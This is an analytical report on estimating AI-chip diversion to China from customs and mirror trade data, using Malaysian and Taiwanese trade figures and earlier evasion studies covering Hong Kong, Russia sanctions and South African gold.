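In *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the law firm White & Case traces these measures to the export control rules. In effect the bands cover two products. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026) notes that the government's fact sheet names the Nvidia H200 and AMD's MI325X. The customs broker Joffroy points out that the bands have upper limits, so more powerful chips fall outside them. The B200 is too fast. The older H100 has the same TPP as the H200, but its bandwidth, about 3,350, is too low. The list of codes does not include bare chips under 8542.31.

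Other lines exempt H200-class goods for particular uses, such as American data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. An analyst with figures for the duty line and all the exemption lines could estimate American imports of H200-class hardware. But importers still report the value of the goods under the ordinary code, so the ordinary statistics still mix H200-class goods with other products. Goods in the three codes that fall outside the bands all go into a single line, 9903.79.02, which covers both B200 servers and ordinary computer parts.

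The duty line might reveal one kind of trade with China. The December 2025 policy allowed sales of these two chips to Chinese buyers in exchange for a 25% fee. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) bars refunds of the duty on re-export, so H200s cleared through American customs on the way to China could appear under it. A server shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia does not.

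### Value per kilogram

Since the codes mix AI servers with ordinary computers, analysts look at the *unit value*, which is the value of a shipment or monthly total divided by its weight or number of pieces. AI hardware is extraordinarily expensive for its weight. A GB200 NVL72, the rack that preceded the GB300 and also holds 72 GPUs, weighs about 1,360 kg. Analysts' estimates for racks of this class run from about $3 million to $4 million. At $3.4 million:

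$3,400,000 ÷ 1,360 kg = $2,500 per kg

A plain server that weighs 25 kg and costs $10,000 is worth $400 per kg. If the average value of a country's imports under 8471.50 rises from $400 to $1,000 per kg, the mix has probably shifted towards AI hardware.

With assumptions about both kinds of machine, the analyst can estimate how far it has shifted. Let u be the observed unit value, a the unit value of AI hardware and b that of everything else. Then

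AI share of weight = (u − b) ÷ (a − b)

If a country imports 1,000 tonnes of goods worth $1 billion under the code in a month, their average value, u, is $1,000 per kg. If AI hardware is worth $2,500 per kg (a) and the other goods $400 per kg (b), AI hardware makes up (1,000 − 400) ÷ (2,500 − 400), or 29%, of the weight. At $2,500 per kg, that hardware is worth $714 million, or 71% of the total value, which would buy 210 racks with about 15,100 GPUs.

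The estimate is sensitive to b, which the analyst rarely knows well. If ordinary servers are worth $600 per kg, perhaps because memory has become more expensive, the AI share of the value falls to 53% and the number of GPUs to about 11,100. Packaging also affects the unit value. Some weights include the crate, and trays shipped without the rack are worth more per kilogram than trays shipped inside it. A smuggler who understates the price lowers the unit value, which makes an AI server look more like an ordinary one.

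Value per piece is harder to interpret. A rack counts as one piece, but its 18 trays count as 18 if they are shipped separately, and a small motherboard also counts as one piece under the same American code. Weight avoids most of this problem, but it isn't recorded for every code. TariffLens' *Parts and accessories, including face plates and lock latches* (2026) shows one line of 8473.30 that counts pieces only. American officials can add a second unit, and in early 2026 they added kilograms for transformers, according to USITC, but not for computers.

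### From dollars to chips

Reports of suspicious trade often turn a monthly dollar value into a number of chips. The calculation is

number of chips = value × AI share ÷ price per chip

The price per chip must cover the same goods as the customs figure. If that figure is for servers, the price has to include each chip's share of the cost of the processors, memory, cooling and case.

Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025) gives $2.74 billion for Malaysia's imports of GPUs from Taiwan in April 2025, from Taiwanese trade data that a user of the social network X had posted. The article states no customs code. Since no six-digit code contains only GPUs, some of the money may have gone on other things. The table converts the figure under four assumed prices, first as if AI hardware made up all of it and then as if it made up half:

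| Assumed goods | Price per GPU | GPUs if all AI | GPUs if half AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 boards at $30,000 each | $30,000 | 91,300 | 45,700 |
| H200 servers, eight GPUs for $300,000 | $37,500 | 73,100 | 36,500 |
| Racks, 72 GPUs for $3.4 million | $47,200 | 58,000 | 29,000 |
| B200 servers, eight GPUs for $500,000 | $62,500 | 43,800 | 21,900 |

The highest estimate is more than four times the lowest, although all of them are based on the same $2.74 billion. Counting dies instead of GPUs would double the figures for the newer racks and servers, because each of their GPUs contains two large dies. A GPU count can also be a misleading measure of computing power, which the controls are meant to limit. If the whole sum were spent on servers, it would buy about 40% fewer B200s than H200s, but the B200s would together have about 36% more total processing performance.

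Weights could help narrow the AI share, but they are a poor guide to a chip's generation. Nvidia's eight-GPU H200 server weighs about 130 kg, so at $300,000 it is worth roughly $2,300 per kg. The difference between that and the newer rack's $2,500 per kg is smaller than the uncertainty in either price.

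## What has this method caught, and missed, in other goods?

Economists compared trading partners' figures to look for evasion long before anyone restricted AI chips. Some of their results have held up well, and at least one was badly wrong. Whether a result held up depended mostly on what they compared the gap between the partners' figures with.

### Missing imports in China

Importers can save on import taxes by declaring less than they bring in. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, reasoned that if this is common, the importing country's figures should leave out more goods where the tax is higher. Freight costs and late paperwork also create gaps between the exporting and importing countries' figures, but there is no obvious reason for those gaps to rise with the tax rate.

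They tested this on Hong Kong's exports to mainland China in 1998. Because China records imports by origin, they counted only Hong Kong's own products and dropped codes where these were less than 1% of what Hong Kong sent. That left 1,663 six-digit codes. The Chinese tax on them (tariff plus value-added tax) averaged 36% and ranged from 13% to 104%. They fitted the line

ln(X) − ln(M) = a + 2.93 × tax rate

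where X is Hong Kong's export figure, M is China's import figure and a is a constant. The left side is the mirror gap with its sign reversed and no allowance for freight, so a larger number means that more has gone missing. Each extra percentage point of tax raised Hong Kong's figure by about 3% relative to China's.

The estimate is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the tax rate accounted for only 2% of the variation in the gaps. The gaps had a standard deviation of 2.03, so the two countries' figures for a single product could easily differ by a factor of seven, while a tax ten points higher changes the ratio between them by only 34%. One product's gap therefore couldn't show that its importers were cheating. Detecting the pattern took many products, and a rough calculation from the standard error suggests that with fewer than about 400 it would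 have been hard to distinguish from noise.

Highly taxed goods might differ from other goods in some way unrelated to evasion, so cases where the motive to evade disappeared are better evidence of evasion than the original correlation. In 1996 the gap for furniture was on average 64% higher for the most heavily taxed products than for the most lightly taxed ones in the same group. After China introduced a uniform rate for furniture in 1997, the difference shrank to about 3%. China also exempted many imports from tariffs, and where the exemption was complete, a higher official rate had no clear effect on the gap.

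Fisman and Wei could also tell roughly how importers cheated. The gap was larger where similar products (those sharing the first four digits of the code) had a lower average tax, as it would be if importers were declaring highly taxed goods as similar, lower-taxed ones. In the data on physical quantities, they found no sign that importers understated the total, but good evidence that they moved goods between codes and some evidence that they understated prices.

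Adding related codes together is the usual way to correct classification errors, but in this case it would also have hidden much of the real evasion. An analyst studying AI hardware probably has to do the calculation twice, once with the codes combined and once with them separate.

### Evasion through a trading hub

*Outsourcing Tariff Evasion* (Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei, 2008) looked at trade routes instead of gaps. It compared other countries' direct exports to mainland China with those sent through Hong Kong, which was the world's largest *entrepôt* (a trading hub that imports goods in order to send them on). The share going through Hong Kong rose with the Chinese tariff, although China charged the same tariff on both routes, so the detour brought no legal tax advantage.

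Ordinary reasons for using a hub, such as cheaper shipping or a trader's local knowledge, don't readily explain why the share rises with the tariff. The pattern also held for standardised goods, which need less of a middleman's expertise. It did not appear for goods sent through Singapore, which offered less scope for evasion.

The method can work even when the two sides' figures agree, because a hub can record every arrival and departure correctly and still attract an unusually large share of the goods that someone has a reason to hide. But that share is even weaker evidence about any particular shipment than a mirror gap is, since honest traders use the same hub.

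### Goods that never reached Central Asia

People evading sanctions need to hide where goods are going rather than what they are worth. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU greatly expanded its bans on exports to Russia, and by the end of the year they covered all or part of 2,182 six-digit product codes. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) tracks EU and British exports to Russia, Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan from 2017 to 2023. The last three belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can move among the four countries with few checks.

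In the months after the invasion, exports to Russia fell to 38% of their earlier level, while exports to Kyrgyzstan rose to 573% of theirs. Across the three smaller countries, exports of sanctioned goods rose roughly 25% to 45% more than exports of other goods. Export figures alone can't show where the goods ended up. Brookings, an American research institute, argued that local buyers could not possibly account for such a surge, but admitted that its evidence was circumstantial.

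The importers' figures supplied part of the answer. The overland route from Europe to Central Asia can run through Russia, so an exporter could name a buyer in Kyrgyzstan and let the goods be unloaded in Russia. The EU would then record an export to Kyrgyzstan that never appeared in Kyrgyzstan's import records. Chupilkin and colleagues call this trade "lost in transit".

They compared annual figures to limit the effect of shipping times. From 2017 to 2021, the two sides' figures for a typical product nearly matched. In 2022 the three countries' import figures fell far below the European export figures, and they fell further in 2023, with more than $2 billion of goods missing each year. The table gives the estimated percentage change in imports recorded per dollar of exports, converted from the paper's logarithms, compared with the same exporters' trade in the same products with the rest of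 the world.

| Goods | Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan | Other neutral neighbours of the customs union |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use (civilian and military) | −49% | −10% |
| Industrial | −57% | −13% |
| Luxury | −49% | −2% |
| Not sanctioned | −38% | −5% |

The change is even clearer in some individual products. For one code covering vehicle parts, the imports recorded by Armenia and Kyrgyzstan were between 89% and 110% of European exports before the war, but only 30% in 2022. For one group of engine parts, the ratio fell from 95% to 17% in a year.

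The last row of the table shows a 38% fall for goods that nobody had banned, so sanctions evasion probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Many Western firms had left the Russian market voluntarily, so buyers there may have needed indirect routes for ordinary goods as well. Some exporters may also have declared banned goods under permitted codes, although the paper reports little sign that this mattered overall. The difference between sanctioned and unsanctioned goods is therefore a safer measure of the effect of sanctions than the whole gap, and it is much smaller.

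Other evidence supports the paper's interpretation, and an innocent change in record-keeping would not produce all of it. India trades heavily with both the EU and Russia but does not border the customs union, and European exports to India did not start going missing. Neighbours outside the union had much smaller gaps, plausibly because border officials record whether goods leave the union. In February 2023 the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia, and losses of those goods then declined relative to losses of unsanctioned ones. Exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries also grew less for products that traders usually buy with letters of credit, which are payment guarantees that require banks to check the customer.

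The mirror gap still caught only part of the rerouting. The study estimates that 50% to 60% of the trade that probably involved middlemen in the three countries was lost in transit. The rest presumably cleared customs there and continued to Russia, which leaves no gap between the European and Central Asian figures. It showed up instead in the three countries' own exports to Russia, where dual-use goods grew to about three and a half times the level that the growth in unsanctioned goods would predict. *Economic Sanctions and Intermediated Trade* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2025) also puts the lost share at around half, but it is by largely the same team, so it is not an independent confirmation.

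Rerouting was also a small part of how Russia replaced its European suppliers. European exports to Russia fell by $65.2 billion compared with the same months before the war, while those to the three neighbours rose by $5.3 billion. China's exports to Russia rose by $20.4 billion. China had imposed no sanctions, so this trade could be open, and comparing European and Central Asian records would not have revealed it.

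### Why the Russian signal was so clear

Normal trade with the three countries was small, so an extra $5.3 billion raised European exports to them by 78%, though Brookings called such sums a rounding error for German and Italian exporters. If $2 billion goes missing from trade worth $200 billion, the gap changes by only 1% of that trade, and a small error in estimating freight could change it as much.

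The change also had a clear starting date. The figures had nearly matched for five years, which gave the researchers a baseline. The sanctions then came with little warning, so traders had no time to build up stocks or prepare new routes. The new routes took only two to four months to appear. If the bans had come in gradually over ten years, the growing gap would have been much harder to separate from ordinary drift in the figures.

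Finally, the sanctions covered thousands of goods. As in the Hong Kong study, errors in individual products tend to cancel out across that many goods, and the researchers could compare banned goods with those outside the ban. A restriction on a single product offers neither advantage.

### The gold that South Africa was said to have lost

The best-known false alarm came from the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD). In July 2016, it announced in *Some countries losing up to 67% of commodity exports to misinvoicing* that South African exporters had under-invoiced $78.2 billion of gold between 2000 and 2014, meaning that they had declared it below its value or not at all. The report behind the announcement referred to "pure smuggling of gold out of the country".

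The calculation was simple. In 2014 dollars, South Africa's trading partners recorded gold imports of $116.2 billion, and South Africa recorded exports of $34.5 billion. UNCTAD added 10% to the export figure for freight and insurance and treated the rest as misinvoicing:

116.2 − (1.1 × 34.5) = $78.2 billion

The mining industry disputed this and commissioned a review from the consultancy Eunomix. *A review of the UNCTAD report on trade misinvoicing* (2017) traced most of the gap to how gold trade is recorded. Central banks hold gold as a financial reserve, and statisticians class such gold as *monetary*. Until 2011 South Africa put most of its gold exports in this class, which the UN Comtrade database leaves out, while its trading partners recorded the same bars as ordinary, non-monetary imports. South Africa also did not publish the destinations of its gold, so there were almost no South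 African figures to compare with India's or Germany's.

South Africa had not hidden the exports. Its central bank published them every quarter in the balance of payments. These are some of the figures that Eunomix collected, in millions of 2014 dollars:

| Year | South Africa's exports in Comtrade | Partners' recorded imports | Exports according to South Africa's central bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 28 | 4,018 | 5,335 |
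| 2005 | 392 | 5,402 | 5,025 |
| 2010 | 247 | 6,525 | 8,736 |
| 2011 | 11,188 | 12,867 | 10,936 |
| 2013 | 6,925 | 16,649 | 6,739 |
| Total, 2000–2014 | 34,505 | 116,654 | 97,586 |

In 2010 the figure from South Africa's trading partners was 26 times South Africa's own figure in Comtrade, but lower than its central bank's. In 2011 South Africa merged the two classes, and its exports in Comtrade rose 45-fold.

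Eunomix put the remaining discrepancy for the whole period at $19.5 billion, or $9.8 billion after UNCTAD's allowance for freight. These totals understate the mismatch because they offset years in which South Africa recorded more against years in which it recorded less. From 2000 to 2010 the central bank recorded about $5 billion more in exports than the partners recorded in imports, so the accusation fails for those years. From 2011 to 2014 the partners recorded $56.9 billion, 76% more than the central bank's $32.4 billion. Eunomix noticed that the partners' figures had risen while South African production was falling. It suggested that importers were counting gold from other African countries as South African because it had been refined there. This is plausible, but Eunomix did not test it and said that the gap needed closer study.

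UNCTAD published a revised report in December 2016. In an accompanying interview, *'Significant discrepancies remain in commodity trading data'* (2016), the head of UNCTAD's commodity research section withdrew the suggestion that the main cause of the discrepancies was intent to deceive, and said nobody could know for certain what caused them. But he maintained that they were too large to come from human error or differences in method. He also complained, reasonably, that the South African trade department had raised its total for gold exports from about $34 billion to about $62 billion after the first report came out.

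The revision kept an estimate of about $57 billion for 2000 to 2010 and dropped 2011 to 2014, because the merged figures no longer showed non-monetary gold separately. The classification of gold explains the discrepancy in the years UNCTAD kept, but the discrepancy in the years it dropped is harder to explain. In early 2017 UNCTAD's secretary-general conceded that the report had been wrong to treat every difference as misinvoicing. UNCTAD still stood by the study later that year, according to Forstater's *Illicit Financial Flows and Trade Misinvoicing* (2017).

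### Why size and persistence misled UNCTAD

A classification rule can create a persistent gap in trade records because it pushes the figures in the same direction every year until someone changes it. South Africa's treatment of gold did this for at least a decade. In its first report, UNCTAD read persistent gaps as fraud, arguing that statistical errors should average out over many years, but this is true only of random errors, such as typing mistakes.

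Another example from the same report is South African platinum. Forstater (2017), in *Gaps in Trade Data ≠ Criminal Money Laundering*, points out that Comtrade had no record of South Africa's platinum exports in 2000 and 2002, although the national revenue service had normal figures for both years. UNCTAD's method counted the missing exports as under-invoicing worth billions of dollars. Taken literally, its estimates would mean that the industry smuggled nearly all its output in 2000 and 2002 but obeyed the law in 2001.

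Zambian copper is closer to the problem of AI chips. Zambia recorded $28.9 billion of copper exports to Switzerland over two decades, but Switzerland recorded almost none of it arriving. Swiss trading companies had bought the copper and sent it elsewhere, and Zambia had recorded the buyer's country instead of the copper's destination. In its revised report, UNCTAD left Switzerland out of the calculation. This removed the exports recorded as going to Switzerland but still counted the imports of the countries that received the copper. The result for Zambia changed from $17.3 billion of over-invoicing to $14.5 billion of under-invoicing. Because leaving out one trading partner reversed the result, the estimate is weak evidence of fraud.

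Global Financial Integrity, a Washington research group that publishes widely quoted estimates of illicit money flows, had the same problem as UNCTAD. Forstater reports that it counted large gold exports to Switzerland as misinvoiced, then cut its figure for India by 85% after finding that official statistics did record them.

None of this shows that South African or Zambian exporters were honest. South Africa's statistician-general called the UNCTAD report "irresponsible" but said he was not denying that misinvoicing exists, according to Engineering News' *Stats SA boss slams UN invoice-fraud report*. He complained that the UN should have consulted the country first, since his office could have explained the gold figures.

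### Conditions for a strong signal

The studies that worked tested predictions that could have failed. If importers were not evading tax, the gap should not have varied with the tax rate or shrunk when China made the rates uniform. If goods for Kyrgyzstan were not stopping in Russia, a restriction on transit should have made no difference. UNCTAD had only the size and persistence of the gap, and ordinary record-keeping can produce both.

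The method also works only if at least one side's records are roughly right. Fisman and Wei treated Hong Kong's export figures as accurate, which is reasonable because the Chinese tax gave nobody a reason to lie to Hong Kong customs. In the Russian case, European exporters declared that the goods had left, even if they gave a false destination. Chupilkin and colleagues say their data do not capture smuggling that neither side records.

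A sudden break in trade data is evidence of evasion only if it comes when the motive changes and the rules for recording the trade also stay the same. South Africa's gold exports in Comtrade changed more abruptly in 2011 than anything in the Russian data, but only because of a change of category. The usual safeguard, comparison with another product, would have failed because the rule applied only to gold. The remedy was to check what South Africa's other agencies had published.

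Even when all these conditions hold, the method reveals patterns across a whole trade, not the conduct of individual traders. Chupilkin and colleagues could show that about two thirds of certain vehicle parts went missing on the way to Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, but not who sold them, who received them or whether a given consignment was illegal. Six-digit codes cover both banned and permitted goods, and some shipments may have been under contracts that the sanctions allowed firms to complete. UNCTAD's revised report, *Trade Misinvoicing in Primary Commodities in Developing Countries* (2016), accepts that explaining the gaps requires analysis of individual transactions. Trade-wide patterns can support a general rule, such as the EU's restriction on transit through Russia, but a case against a particular company needs the customs declarations and invoices.

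## What do customs data show about AI hardware in Southeast Asia?

In the spring of 2025, Taiwan's export figures raised suspicions that Nvidia's chips were reaching China through Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* put Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia at $1.87 billion in March, up 366% from $402 million a year earlier. In March 2023 they had been $3.4 million. The $2.74 billion of GPUs reported for April comes from a longer series that a pseudonymous user of X, kakashiii111, posted in May. Nenni (2025), in *Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Malaysia Break New Record*, reproduces it:

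| Period | Exports from Taiwan to Malaysia, $ million |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 817 |
| 2023 | 1,276 |
| 2024 | 4,877 |
| January 2025 | 1,120 |
| February 2025 | 627 |
| March 2025 | 1,960 |
| April 2025 | 2,740 |
| January to April 2025 | 6,450 |

The total for four months of 2025 was about a third higher than the total for all of 2024. The timing added to the suspicion. In March, Washington had asked Malaysia to track every shipment of high-end Nvidia processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. asks Malaysia to 'monitor every shipment'*.

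But these are one country's export figures, and a surge in them is not a mirror gap. The exporters declared the goods and named Malaysia as the destination. Checking whether the goods arrived and stayed there requires records from Malaysia and the countries it sells to.

### Three figures for one month

The sources disagree even on Taiwan's exports for March 2025. Tom's Hardware gives $1.87 billion and kakashiii111 gives $1.96 billion, while TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives $2.40 billion for computer systems.

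A broader product category can't by itself explain why TrendForce's figure of $2.40 billion is the highest. TrendForce gives $161 million for March 2024, while Tom's Hardware gives $402 million. A category that included everything in the Tom's Hardware figure and more could not have been smaller a year earlier. TrendForce published on 12 May, when April's data were already out, so its figure may be April's, labelled with the wrong month. That would explain both numbers, but neither outlet gives enough detail to confirm it.

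The smaller difference, between $1.87 billion and $1.96 billion, seems to arise because the figures cover different categories of goods. The lower figure, from Tom's Hardware, covers customs heading 8471, which includes laptops as well as AI servers. Taiwan also exported $61 million of computer parts (heading 8473) to Malaysia that month, which brings the total to $1.93 billion. That leaves a gap of only $25 million, but the two headings don't match the post's figure for 2023 either. The post describes its March 2025 figure as a 3,400% increase on 2023, which implies about $56 million in March 2023, while the two headings add up to only $30 million. The series therefore probably includes a third category, and its label "GPUs" is a guess about what the codes contain.

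Annual data show a similar pattern. OEC, a website that compiles trade statistics, puts Malaysia's computer imports in 2023 at $3.35 billion and lists Vietnam as the third-largest supplier, at $181 million. Taiwan supplied less than Vietnam by OEC's figures, yet the GPU series shows Taiwan exporting $1.28 billion to Malaysia that year.

### What Malaysia recorded

Malaysia's own figures confirm that a great deal of equipment arrived. The Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin April 2025* (2025) shows that imports of capital goods, or machines that businesses use, rose 114% from a year earlier to RM23.6 billion. Imports of Taiwanese origin doubled to RM13.6 billion, and those of American origin more than doubled to RM18.5 billion. Electrical and electronic products accounted for nearly all of the American increase.

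Nobody appears to have published a mirror comparison by product code for the 2025 surge. One should be possible, because AI policy researcher Lennart Heim, in a post that Tom's Hardware reproduces, identified 8471.80 as the six-digit code whose trade pattern looked like that of AI chips. Malaysia's monthly bulletins give only totals for each country, which allow a much cruder check.

Malaysia's April imports from Taiwan were worth $3.1 billion, at about 4.4 ringgit to the dollar. If $2.74 billion of that was GPUs, all other Taiwanese goods came to less than $0.4 billion. A year earlier, when GPU shipments were far smaller, Malaysia imported $1.4 billion of Taiwanese goods, and imports other than GPUs are unlikely to have shrunk so much since then.

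Four months together give a similar result. If the GPU exports of 2024 were spread evenly over the year, January to April accounted for $1.6 billion, and exports rose by about $4.8 billion between the two periods. Malaysia's imports of all Taiwanese goods rose from RM34.6 billion to RM48.8 billion, or by about $3.7 billion at the exchange rates of the time, so over $1 billion of the increase in exports seems to be missing from the import figures.

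Origin rules could account for the whole shortfall, so it is not evidence of diversion. Malaysia's imports of American origin rose by a further $3.8 billion over the same months, and that rise would include the missing value if importers declared some machines from Taiwan as American. The GPU series may also contain goods that aren't GPUs. But machines that were only transferred between planes in Kuala Lumpur would leave the same shortfall. Only figures by product and country of consignment could separate these possibilities.

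The monthly totals do extend the Malaysian series into 2026. In the next table, the April figures come from the statistics department, and the July 2026 figures come from *July 2026 Trade Performance* (2026), a release by Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI). The July 2025 figures are calculated from the growth rates in that release. All figures are in billions of ringgit. Every column except capital goods covers all products.

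| Month | Imports of Taiwanese origin | Imports of US origin | Capital goods imports | Exports to China | Exports to Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 11.0 | 14.1 | 7.5 |
| April 2025 | 13.6 | 18.5 | 23.6 | 14.4 | 7.3 |
| July 2025 | 15.2 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 6.4 |
| July 2026 | 14.4 | 13.0 | 22.5 | 20.6 | 10.2 |

Malaysia's imports from Taiwan were higher in July 2025 than during the April surge that caused alarm, and they were still close to the July level a year later, so the increase lasted. In the first seven months of 2026 they grew by 13%, less than Malaysia's total imports.

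Taiwan's figures are harder to extend. In August 2025, kakashiii111's *Random Memories from When Nvidia and Singapore Were in a Relationship* put Taiwan's GPU shipments to Southeast Asia at over $8 billion, without giving the customs codes or the period covered. A year later, Taiwan's exports to the region were still growing by 42% a year, according to Business Today's *Taiwan's Surging Exports Spillover To Malaysia's E&E Sector* (2026), but that figure covers all goods and about ten countries.

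### Where Malaysia's exports went

There was no jump in Malaysia's exports to China or Hong Kong in April 2025, as there should have been if Malaysian traders had openly sent the machines on to China. Malaysia's total exports rose by RM18.9 billion from a year earlier, and re-exports alone by RM10.6 billion, but exports to China rose by only RM0.3 billion and those to Hong Kong fell slightly. Exports grew mainly to the United States (RM6.0 billion), Singapore (RM4.8 billion), Mexico (RM2.5 billion) and Taiwan itself (RM2.2 billion).

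One month's exports might not include machines that spent a few weeks in a warehouse. From January to April, Malaysia's exports to China fell by RM1.6 billion and its exports to Hong Kong rose by RM4.4 billion. The net increase is about $0.6 billion, a tenth of the supposed GPU arrivals. A fall in other exports could have hidden a larger rise in servers, but these figures make large, openly declared re-exports to China unlikely.

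OEC's figures for September 2024, an earlier month, are the closest thing to a product-level check. Malaysia's computer imports that month were about RM7.3 billion, up RM6.1 billion from September 2023, while its computer exports were about RM3.8 billion, up RM1.8 billion. The United States was the largest destination for those exports. In 2023, Malaysia had exported more computers than it imported. The change suggests that most of the additional computers either stayed in the country or were exported under another description.

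AI servers may be going from Malaysia to China through Singapore, but no one seems to have published a comparison that tracks them along that route. Malaysia's exports of electrical and electronic products to Singapore rose by RM3.4 billion in April 2025, but the bulletin does not show how much of this was computers or where the goods went next. Malaysia's imports from Singapore barely changed, but Malaysia records imports by country of origin, so a Taiwanese server shipped from a warehouse in Singapore would count as an import from Taiwan.

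Chinese data would provide the most direct test. If Taiwanese servers came through Malaysia and were declared honestly, China would record more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China. No one appears to have published a calculation of that gap for the server codes since the controls began, which is the largest hole in the public evidence.

Malaysia's exports to China and Hong Kong rose in 2026. In July it sent RM3.8 billion (about $0.9 billion) more to Hong Kong than a year earlier, enough to buy 15,000 to 25,000 GPUs in complete servers. Electronics led the growth, but Malaysia also makes and packages many ordinary chips. China's share of Malaysian exports slipped from 11.4% to 11.0% over the first seven months of the year because exports to other places grew faster. But exports to Hong Kong grew faster than average in July, so an analyst with access to the detailed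 product codes should probably start with Hong Kong.

### Rival explanations for the surge

Diversion is one of at least five explanations for the arrivals. They make different predictions about what should happen after a machine reaches Malaysia:

| Explanation | Onward exports from Malaysia | Computing capacity installed in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion to China | More to China or Hong Kong, or machines leaving under false descriptions | Well below what the imports could supply |
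| Data-centre building in Johor | No change | Rises with imports, after a delay |
| Server assembly | More finished servers, mostly to large data-centre markets | Little change |
| Stockpiling before a rule change | A rise only when owners release the stock | Little change until then |
| Chinese firms renting computing power | No change | Rises with imports, after a delay |

Data-centre building is the best-supported explanation for 2025. Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, attracted over $25 billion of investment from companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and ByteDance in the 18 months to March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, several times the value of the GPU series up to that point. State-level figures also fit, though only for one month. In January 2026 Malaysia's capital goods imports fell by RM4.1 billion from a year earlier, and Johor's total imports fell by RM1.8 billion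 while the country's rose, according to a copy of the statistics department's report on the website VNBIS. If Johor imports servers for its own data centres, its imports should fall in this way when construction pauses.

Server assembly fits the 2025 data poorly but the 2026 data rather better. An assembly industry imports parts and exports machines. In April 2025, however, imports of intermediate goods, which include parts, fell by 1.7% while imports of capital goods more than doubled. In March, Taiwan had shipped about thirty times as much under the heading for computers as under the one for parts. This evidence against assembly is somewhat weaker because accelerator cards declared under Heim's code, 8471.80, would probably count as capital goods even if a Malaysian factory then built them into servers. Heim mentioned processing in Malaysia before shipment elsewhere as one possibility,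 alongside a rush to beat new controls. The rise in exports to Mexico, where factories build servers for American buyers, is also consistent with some such processing.

By July 2026 Malaysia's trade pattern had changed. Imports of intermediate goods were up 41%, which the trade ministry attributed to parts and accessories for capital goods. Exports to the United States were up 80%, and exports to Taiwan had nearly doubled, so Malaysia now sold more to Taiwan than it bought. Taiwan's August figures are consistent with this, showing imports from Southeast Asia up 78%. Malaysia was evidently supplying AI hardware as well as buying it. An analyst would therefore need to rule out a large manufacturing trade as the explanation for Malaysia's growing re-exports in 2026 before treating them as diverted servers.

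Customs records look the same whether a Malaysian data centre rents its computing power to Chinese firms or to other customers. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Seer and Tseng, who write for a Taiwanese think tank, estimate in *Courting the "compute neutrals"* that the drives held roughly 4.8 petabytes. The chips stayed in Malaysia, and only files went to China. Seer and Tseng argue that controls on where chips are shipped will have gaps as long as they ignore where people use the chips.

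China's use of data centres abroad seems to be large. Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) cites research that attributes about 24% of China's AI computing capacity to remote data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. The commercial data vendor TradeInt lists ByteDance's Malaysian company as the importer of $5.09 billion of goods in 2025, compared with $17.64 billion for all Malaysian imports under heading 8471. The ByteDance figure should be treated with caution, because TradeInt doesn't say what the goods were and its list ranks a company with larger imports below ByteDance. If the figure is even roughly right, a Chinese group was importing equipment under its own name on a scale comparable to the whole surge. This would make little sense as a smuggling method, but the imports could explain much of the demand.

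Installed capacity could distinguish these explanations from diversion, because running servers use electricity. If all $6.45 billion from early 2025 had bought eight-GPU H200 servers at $300,000 each, the 21,500 servers would draw about 220 megawatts at Nvidia's rated maximum of 10.2 kilowatts each. B200 servers, at $500,000 and 14.3 kilowatts each, would draw about 185 megawatts. These estimates are close, so uncertainty about the type of chip matters less here than in counting GPUs. Electricity use well below this range in the following year would suggest that the machines were in storage, had left, or had never been AI servers.

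There is no public count of the AI chips in Malaysian data centres, though it would be the most useful figure to compare with the country's imports. A comparison does exist for one company. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting which suggests that the cloud provider Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported.

### Policy dates as tests

A rule change can help separate the explanations, because trade should respond differently under each one. The monthly data cover three rule changes before November 2026, and none was followed by a clear break that only diversion could explain.

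The American AI Diffusion Rule would have limited chip exports to most countries, including Malaysia, from 15 May 2025. If buyers stockpiled chips before the deadline, imports should have peaked in April and slumped afterwards. Malaysia's imports of American origin followed this pattern, falling from RM18.5 billion in April to RM16.0 billion in May, according to MATRADE's *Malaysia's Trade Performance January-May 2025*, a summary from the government's export agency. By August they had fallen to RM9.8 billion, as MATRADE's *Malaysia's Trade Performance August 2025* (2025) shows. Imports from Taiwan also dipped in May, but they had passed their April level by July. However, the US government announced two days before the deadline that it would not enforce the rule, so buyers had no reason to stop. Some of the April peak was probably early buying, but the later Taiwanese figures show strong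 demand without a deadline.

In July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit for the export, transit or transhipment of high-performance AI chips of American origin. If traders had been sending many of these chips to China openly, exports to China and Hong Kong should have fallen from August. But exports to China grew by 10% in August and 3% in September. Exports to Hong Kong fell by 13% in September, according to MATRADE's *Malaysia's Trade Performance September 2025* (2025). By November, however, they were RM1.3 billion higher than a year earlier (Department of Statistics Malaysia, 2025), and in January 2026 they reached a record. Malaysia also continued to import machines. In October 2025 its imports from Taiwan were up 35% and its capital goods imports were up 52%, according to VNBIS (2025).

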